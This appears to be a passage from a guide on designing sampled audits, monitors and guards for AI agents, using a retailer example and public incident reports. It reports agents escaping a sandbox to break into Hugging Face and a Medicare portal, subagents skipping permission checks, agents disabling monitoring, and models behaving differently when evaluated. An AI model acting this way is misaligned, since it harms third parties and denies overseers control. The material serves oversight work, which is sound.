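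A "low-risk" action must also have a low expected loss. The $50,000 payment is harmful as often as the $50 refund, but its expected loss is a thousand times higher.

### Estimating p and L

Both positions depend on figures that the operator can't measure well. If reviewers examine 10,000 random refunds and find nothing wrong, p could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the inline check on a $50 refund would prevent $0.012 of losses and cost $0.009, so even a large, clean review can't settle whether the check is worthwhile for the smaller of the two refunds.

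Reviewers can find rare failures faster by looking where warning signs appear, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends for audits of research done by AI. But a sample chosen for its warning signs will contain an unusually high share of harmful actions, so the retailer should keep it separate from the random sample it uses to estimate p. The retailer should also re-estimate p after a new attack or a change of model.

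L is hardest to estimate for leaks and for actions that make other actions possible. The deployment study in *LatentRiskBench* replays flagged actions in a sandbox, where they have no real effect, to check whether they would have caused harm. An operator could use such replays to estimate L without waiting for a real loss.

Many decisions don't require precise figures. If p is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the break-even loss is between about $11 and $1,080. Across that range, the check is worthwhile for a $50,000 payment but not for a $5 voucher. For actions in between, the retailer can check until it has better data, or set a limit that reduces L.

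The guard's error rates can matter just as much. On requests that Ji and colleagues wrote to be ambiguous, auto mode's classifier caught 29.7% of the harmful actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. With those rates and the same p, the break-even loss would be about $21,500. Harmful actions are probably far more common among such requests, which would lower the figure, but operators shouldn't assume that a guard's best published rates apply to their own work.

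### Two incidents that came to light late

In July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed two intrusions by its own models during internal tests. The incidents show the harm that can result when an intrusion is discovered late. They don't show how often ordinary agents cause such harm, because the models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to solve security exercises without internet access. They exploited an internal store of software packages to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. On 11 July they ran commands on servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from one compromised worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and the intrusion continued until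 13 July.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a day after its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. In the meantime, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials but couldn't undo the copying of private data. L would also have been hard to estimate for the first steps, since few operators would assign a large value to a note in a package store.

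OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' reasoning, weren't running on these evaluations, so OpenAI doesn't blame sampling for the delay. An internal team had already noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June.

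OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. But the claim is plausible because the harm took days to develop, and a monitor can stop later commands without holding every command for a verdict. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A nightly audit could have come too late to prevent a 13-hour escalation.

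The second intrusion took much longer to discover. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI began that review only after the Hugging Face incident, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

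OpenAI then took another four weeks to email the agency, on 10 September, and the agency's security team first looked at the message the following afternoon. For 12 weeks after the intrusion, Services Australia had no warning from OpenAI that it needed to fix the flaw. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had also failed to detect the breach.

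Even then, the size of the loss was unclear. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the material the model retrieved, but says the model didn't access individual patient records. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). None of these accounts attributes the delay to sampling.

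The reversible share v depends on the total time from the action to its repair. An audit that finds a leak within a day recovers little if the people who can fix it don't hear about it for another month.

### Sort actions by how they can go wrong

The table sorts typical actions by how much of the harm the operator can reverse, how large the loss could be and how quickly it occurs. "Full asynchronous review" means that a guard examines every such action soon after it runs. Spending limits, running totals and logs written in ordinary code should cover every action in the table. The categories are starting points for a company like the retailer, which should move an action to another category when its own figures for p, L or B change enough to warrant it.

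| Action | Can the operator reverse the harm? | Possible loss | Speed of harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one customer's order | Mostly, if the data stays inside the company | Very small | Slow, over many lookups | Sampled audit |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Very small | None until someone sends it | Sampled audit |
| Refund $50 to the original card | Partly | Small, unless repeated | Days | Full asynchronous review |
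| Edit a file under version control | Yes, until the file runs | Small to large | Starts when the file runs | Full asynchronous review, completed before the file runs |
| Write to a store that other agents can read | Partly | Hard to estimate | Hours | Full asynchronous review, with alerts within minutes |
| Refund $5,000 | Partly | Large | Hours to days | Hold |
| Pay a new supplier's $50,000 invoice, due next week | Hardly, once the money has gone | Large | Starts at payment | Hold |
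| Email an offer to every customer | No | Large | Seconds | Hold |
| Send $50,000 by instant transfer for a purchase that can't wait | Hardly | Large | Seconds | Inline check |
| Email personal data outside the company | No | Medium to large | Seconds | Inline check |
| Fetch an outside web page | No, if the address contains private data | Small to large | Immediate | Inline check, because the agent needs the page |
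| Give an account administrator rights | Yes, but not what its user does in the meantime | Large | Minutes | Inline check |

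## Design the sampled audit

The retailer lets order lookups and draft replies run without waiting for a guard model, so it relies mainly on a later review to learn when one goes wrong. To design that review, it has to decide what counts as one item, how many items to read, which groups to sample more heavily, who reads them and how soon.

### Review whole sessions

A session is everything that follows from one instruction, including the work of any subagents. The retailer could randomly sample single tool calls instead of whole sessions, but reviewers would still have about 20,000 calls a day to read. A 1% sample of sessions contains 2,000 sessions a day, with an average of 10 calls each.

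Sampling whole sessions is better than sampling individual calls for finding failures that span several calls. In the address leak, one call looks up a customer's address and another emails it to the wrong company. A 1% sample of sessions includes both calls 1% of the time, but a 1% sample of calls includes both only once in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer might still not see them side by side.

Reviewers can sample whole sessions and still judge each step. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, sampled 313 of 3,042 runs, and experts labelled all 3,487 steps in them. Steps from one run often share a cause, so they provide less information than the same number of steps from separate runs. The retailer should therefore base its margins of error on the number of sessions.

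Some harm shows only across sessions, as with the employee whose instructions lead to 5,000 address lookups in a week. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' summary of a 186-page document, Anthropic caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. The retailer could add a second, smaller audit by sampling a few employees each week and reading all of each employee's sessions together.

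### Keep the logs of every session

Reviewers may read only 1% of sessions, but they need access to the rest. When they find a wrong refund, the retailer can search every other session for the same mistake and list all the affected customers. At about 7,000 tokens per session, a day's logs take up roughly 6 gigabytes as plain text, so storing them is cheap.

Two incidents at Anthropic show what happens when records are missing. ai.rud.is reports that in the first, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no record.

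The second incident involved a filter for biological-weapons content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a single setting disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so nothing reached reviewers. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used a model to reread them, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Only 62 of these came from outside deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. An operator should therefore store transcripts separately from guard verdicts, so one wrong setting can't remove both.

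The agent must not be able to switch the logging off either. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report on how AI companies delegate work to their own agents.

Logs also have to be kept long enough for auditors to find faults. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. OpenAI documented its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal 55 days after it happened, so the evidence would already have been deleted under a 30-day limit.

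Keeping conversations for a long time puts customers' privacy at risk. Uber records the guard's decision, the policy version and the outcome for every interaction. But Pal and colleagues say it keeps message content only for a sample, which it redacts or minimises and deletes on a schedule. This protects customers, but Uber can't then search all past conversations for a newly discovered fault. An operator whose agent can move money has a stronger case for keeping full transcripts for a few months, with tight limits on who may read them.

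### How many reviews it takes to see a fault

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the retailer's instructions goes wrong, which makes 20 faults a day. If an audit reads a random share s of the sessions and recognises every fault it reads, the chance that it sees at least one of K faults is:

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ

With s at 1% and K at 20, the chance is 18% a day. Over 15 days K rises to 300, and the chance reaches 95%.

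| Sessions reviewed per day | Chance of seeing a fault that day | Days for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.1%) | 2% | 150 |
| 2,000 (1%) | 18% | 15 |
| 10,000 (5%) | 64% | 3 |
| 28,000 (14%) | 95% | 1 |

An audit's power depends on the number of sessions reviewed, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to it. A company with a tenth of the retailer's traffic and the same fault rate would have only 2 faults a day, and a 1% audit would need about 150 days to reach 95%.

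An audit can find no faults even when many exist. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that n random reviews all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. After 2,000 clean reviews, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.15%, which could still mean 300 faults a day, 15 times the number assumed here. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean reviews.

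Small audits are common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes AI agents that collect results from research papers. Another agent checked the numbers extracted from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the rule of three, up to 10% of papers could still contain such an error, even if the checking agent missed nothing. The developers plan to scale up the audits.

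An operator can use the rule in reverse to choose the audit's size. If the retailer wants to show within a week that fewer than 1 in 5,000 sessions go wrong, it needs 15,000 clean reviews, or about 2,150 a day.

### Review risky sessions more often

The retailer can find far more faults with the same 2,000 reviews if it focuses them on high-risk sessions. These might include sessions with a large refund, an email to a new address or several blocked calls. Suppose this group makes up 2% of sessions (4,000 a day) and contains 80% of the faults (16 a day). Reviewing half of the group takes 2,000 reviews and finds 8 faults a day on average, compared with 0.2 for a random sample of all sessions.

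But this audit would exclude the other 196,000 sessions, so reviewers couldn't tell whether those sessions really contain only 4 faults. Suppose someone learns to plant instructions in delivery notes, and 1 in 200 ordinary sessions starts to go wrong. That would add 980 faults a day, and reviewers who read only the high-risk group would find none of them.

If the retailer moves 500 of its reviews to ordinary sessions, it will find 6 high-risk faults a day instead of 8. Those 500 reviews will normally find a fault only about once in three months, but during the new attack they would find two or three a day.

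The retailer can't simply add up what the two groups find. Each finding has to count for the number of sessions that it represents:

estimated faults = sum over groups of (sessions in group ÷ sessions reviewed) × faults found

Each fault found in the high-risk group represents about 4,000 ÷ 1,500 = 2.7 faults, and each fault found in ordinary sessions represents 196,000 ÷ 500 = 392. If reviewers find 42 faults in high-risk sessions and one in an ordinary session in a week, the weighted estimate is 112 + 392 = 504 faults in 1.4 million sessions, or 0.036%. Dividing the 43 faults found by the 14,000 reviews would give 0.31%, more than eight times the weighted estimate.

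The weighted estimate is right on average but very uncertain, because a single finding supplies most of it. The number of ordinary faults that week could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 2,200. The retailer can trust the high-risk figure much sooner than the total.

Without weights, results from an enriched sample describe only that sample. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reviewed 300 runs of a coding agent. These included all 117 runs that its rules rated high-risk and 171 medium-risk runs, chosen partly because they changed something or ended unresolved. Reviewers agreed with the rules' rating in 92.7% of cases, but the paper warns against applying that rate to other areas.

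### Choose a reviewer and test it

At five minutes each, 2,000 reviews a day take human reviewers 167 hours, or about 21 full-time shifts. A model can do the first reading for much less. It reads each finished session once, using about 7,000 tokens, while ten inline call checks that reread the history use 47,500. The retailer could therefore have a model read all 200,000 sessions for about 15% of the tokens the inline checks use. Sampling mainly saves people's time or the cost of an expensive model.

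A second reason to oversample the high-risk group is that the reviewer's false flags can easily outnumber rare faults. If the reviewer wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless sessions, 2,000 random reviews produce on average 8 false flags and 0.2 real faults, so about 2% of the flags are real. In the high-risk group, the same number of reviews produces 8 false flags and up to 8 real ones.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% may be optimistic for a model. Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on three benchmarks of completed runs, where its accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 89.2% and averaged 83.0%. GPT-5.4 had the same average. These benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful runs than live traffic, so the figures can't be converted directly into a false-alarm rate. But a reviewer that flagged even 5% of harmless sessions would produce 100 false flags a day from 2,000 reviews.

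The standard way to allow for such errors comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests. If the true fault rate is p, and the reviewer has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, the share of sessions flagged is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives:

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

The correction works well when faults are fairly common. If a reviewer with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% flags 24 of 2,000 sessions, the estimated fault rate is (1.2% − 0.4%) ÷ 82.6%, or about 1%.

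The formula stops giving useful estimates when the fault rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. The reviewer would flag about 8 sessions on an average day, nearly all of them harmless, and could easily flag 5 or 11 by chance. With 5 flags, the formula gives a fault rate of −0.18%, which is impossible. With 11, it gives 0.18%, or about 360 faults a day instead of the actual 20.

More reviews reduce this variation, but they can't correct a wrong value of f. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate is actually 0.5% and the retailer uses 0.4%, the estimate approaches 13 times the true fault rate as the sample grows. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.5 million sessions already known to be harmless.

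For rare faults, it is better to check flags one by one and remove the false ones. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which audited the sessions used to train an AI model, confirmed every finding on the raw event logs before acting on it. The retailer's second reviewer could check 8 flags this way in well under an hour.

Checking the flags doesn't reveal what the first reviewer missed. With a miss rate of 17%, the 1% audit needs 18 days instead of 15 for a 95% chance of catching a fault. An operator can measure the miss rate by planting known faults among the sessions. Pistillo and colleagues point to two established versions of this test. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results they don't know in advance. If reviewers catch 83 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate on such faults is probably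 between 74% and 90%. Their catch rate on real faults may be lower, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Reviewers should also work without seeing the guard's verdict or anyone's suggested answer. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a second expert checked a sheet of suggested labels and left 295 of 300 unchanged, either because the labels were very good or because the expert may have relied on them. The experts in *How GUI Agents Fail* worked blind, which avoids this ambiguity.

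A model can also score every session while people label a random sample to correct its scores. The operator takes the model's average score over all sessions, then adds the average difference between human and model scores in the sample, weighted to account for each session's chance of selection. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method of this kind in simulation. When people labelled a random 12% of the sessions, the estimate's average error was about 0.02. Correcting the model with up to 4,800 labels collected beforehand left an error of at least 0.077, partly because those labels missed many kinds of session that appeared later. This is good evidence for labelling a random sample of current traffic. An error of 0.02 would be fine for estimating a success rate of 70%, but it is 200 times the retailer's fault rate.

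### Set a deadline for the repair

The deadline should cover the time from the action to the repair. Pistillo and colleagues divide this into the time until a monitor flags the action, the time until a person reviews it, and the time until someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another 2.5 hours. A target for review time alone would have made the response look fast despite that delay.

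The retailer can recover 60% of a wrong refund the next day, so reviewers should finish reviewing refund sessions by the next morning. They can take a few days to review draft replies. *Avalon-M1* describes a round of checks every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Only code can search every record at that pace. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers handling 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them.

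Reviewers who fall behind should start with the flags for problems that could do the most harm. They shouldn't drop long or difficult sessions from the random sample, because the remaining sessions would make the agent look safer than it is.

Someone must also be responsible for the audit. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the office of US Representative Casar asked the company whether it had collected the test environments' network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

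### Dodge's plan and rare faults

An operator might hope to review only a small sample until a problem appears, then review everything until the problem has passed. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published such a plan for factories in 1943. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row, i, are free of defects. They then check only a random share, s, until they find a defect, and then return to checking every item.

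If defects occur independently at a rate p, the long-run share of items inspected is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁱ)

For the retailer, suppose s is 1% and i is 1,000 sessions:

| True fault rate | Sessions reviewed | Faults never reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 1 in 200 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The plan responds strongly to common faults but hardly at all to rare ones. At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, a thousand sessions in a row are clean 90% of the time, so full review lasts only about 1,050 sessions on average, or less than eight minutes of the retailer's traffic. To review even half of all sessions at that fault rate, the retailer would have to require about 46,000 clean sessions in a row before ending full review.

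Reviewer errors can also cause too much review. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the plan would keep returning to full review and end up covering about 38% of sessions, or 76,000 a day, almost entirely because of false flags. The retailer should therefore switch to full review only after a fault is confirmed.

Dodge also assumed that inspectors could remove a defective item before it left the factory, but a refund has already gone out by the time it is audited. For the full phase to protect customers, the retailer would have to hold refunds or check them inline until the clean run was complete. Used that way, the plan is a sensible response to a sudden, widespread fault, such as a new model that misreads the returns policy in 1% of sessions.

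### Whether audits deter an agent

Random audits can deter people who are never audited, because they know they might be. An employee who uses the agent to send a friend a false $50 refund faces a 1% chance that someone reads the session, so a penalty worth more than $5,000, such as losing a job, outweighs the gain. After 69 such refunds, there is a 50% chance that the audit has included at least one. The retailer should therefore tell its staff that the audits exist.

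The same reasoning about deterrence doesn't apply well to the agent. An audit can't deter an agent from a mistake it doesn't know it is making, such as misunderstanding a request. If planted text has hijacked the agent, an audit that finds the session doesn't penalize the person who wrote the text. Deterrence could work only on an agent that knows about the audit and would change its behavior to avoid the consequences. No published experiment seems to have tested whether random audits deter such an agent.

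Pistillo and colleagues cite several studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. An agent that could tell which sessions reviewers would read might therefore behave well only in those. The retailer should choose sessions after they end, with a random method that the agent can't see or influence.

Using audit findings in training can change an agent's behaviour, but punishing only what reviewers catch could teach the model either to avoid harm or to avoid detection. When Anthropic added a monitor to some of its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Until someone shows that audits deter agents, an operator should credit audits only with the faults they find and the repeat faults they prevent.

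### Use the audit to measure the inline guard

An inline guard's records show what it blocked, but not the harmful actions it passed, so the retailer has to audit passed sessions to estimate the miss rate. Suppose the guard correctly blocks 80 harmful actions a day and misses 20, each in a separate session, so its true miss rate is 20%. Over 30 days, an audit that samples 1% of passed sessions and catches every harmful action in them would find about 6 of the 600 misses. Six findings are consistent with 7 to 44 misses a day, or a miss rate of 8% to 35%. Sampling high-risk sessions at a higher rate narrows the range for those sessions. If the guard produces a score, reviewers can also read more of the sessions just below its threshold, as banks do in below-the-line testing.

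Estimating how many harmful actions the guard blocks also requires an audit. If the guard also stops 8,000 harmless calls a day, only 1% of its blocks are correct. Reviewing 200 random blocks a day would find about 2 correct ones, or 60 in a month, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Test a new guard in shadow mode

A guard in shadow mode checks live traffic, but the system records its verdicts without acting on them. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber uses this mode when it introduces a new guard policy. Each policy first has to pass tests on curated examples, attacks and sampled production traffic, and then a human review. It then runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic. If the results are good, Uber lets it block a limited share of requests before deploying it fully. The policy stays frozen throughout, so Uber deploys the same version it tested, and Uber can return to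 the old policy if something goes wrong.

The most informative cases are those where the two guards disagree. Suppose the retailer runs a new guard in shadow mode for a week, and reviewers examine every disagreement:

| Disagreement | Calls | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new guard would block | 900 | 30 | 870 |
| Only the current guard blocks | 1,400 | 10 | 1,390 |

The new guard would catch 20 more harmful calls and wrongly stop 520 fewer harmless ones. The retailer can conclude this without reading any case where the guards agree, because those cases affect both guards' error counts equally.

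The retailer still can't tell from disagreements alone how good either guard is, since both may pass the same attack. It therefore needs to review some agreements too, as Uber does when it compares its guard with a stronger model. Pal and colleagues stress that a disagreement should be investigated and is not necessarily an error. They also keep related conversations and variants of the same attack together when they divide examples between improving a policy and testing it. Otherwise, a policy could pass the test because the test included close copies of examples its developers had already used.

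Shadow mode can't show how the agent would react to being blocked by the new guard. A real block at step 3 might lead the agent to retry, give up or find another route, but in shadow mode the agent carries on to step 4. The retailer should treat later flags in that session with caution, and measure retries during the limited rollout.

A shadow guard also needs capacity. Shadowing all the retailer's checks would add another 122 per second at peak, while shadowing a random 10% of sessions would add about 12. The shadow guard should run on separate machines so that it can't delay the live one.

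### What AI companies do now

Anthropic gives the most detailed public account of its sampling rates. ai.rud.is lists how much of the company's internal traffic its AI monitors read after the fact:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Model output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% |
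| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

Anthropic runs two monitors. One reads only the model's output and covers the traffic with extended reasoning, while the other also reads the prompt and covers the rest. Anthropic samples more heavily where agents can do more. But according to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened on the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If ten sessions go wrong there, the chance that the monitor reads any of them is about 2%. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

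People read far less. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. AI filters these further, and staff review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of the company's agent activity on its most-used internal platform. They also infer from OpenAI's figures that OpenAI escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic's rate, the retailer's staff would read at most one session every five days.

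Those shares look tiny partly because the companies run so many agents. A more serious weakness is that human reviewers see only what a monitor has flagged, so their reviews can't show how much the monitors miss. The report also finds that neither company has published a test of its human reviewers with planted faults. Apollo Research tests AI monitors for both companies and has an interest in more testing, but Anthropic also says it did not run extensive evaluations of its human review step. Even if Anthropic chose all 50 of its weekly reviews at random, it would need 60 weeks without a finding to rule out a fault rate above 1 in 1,000.
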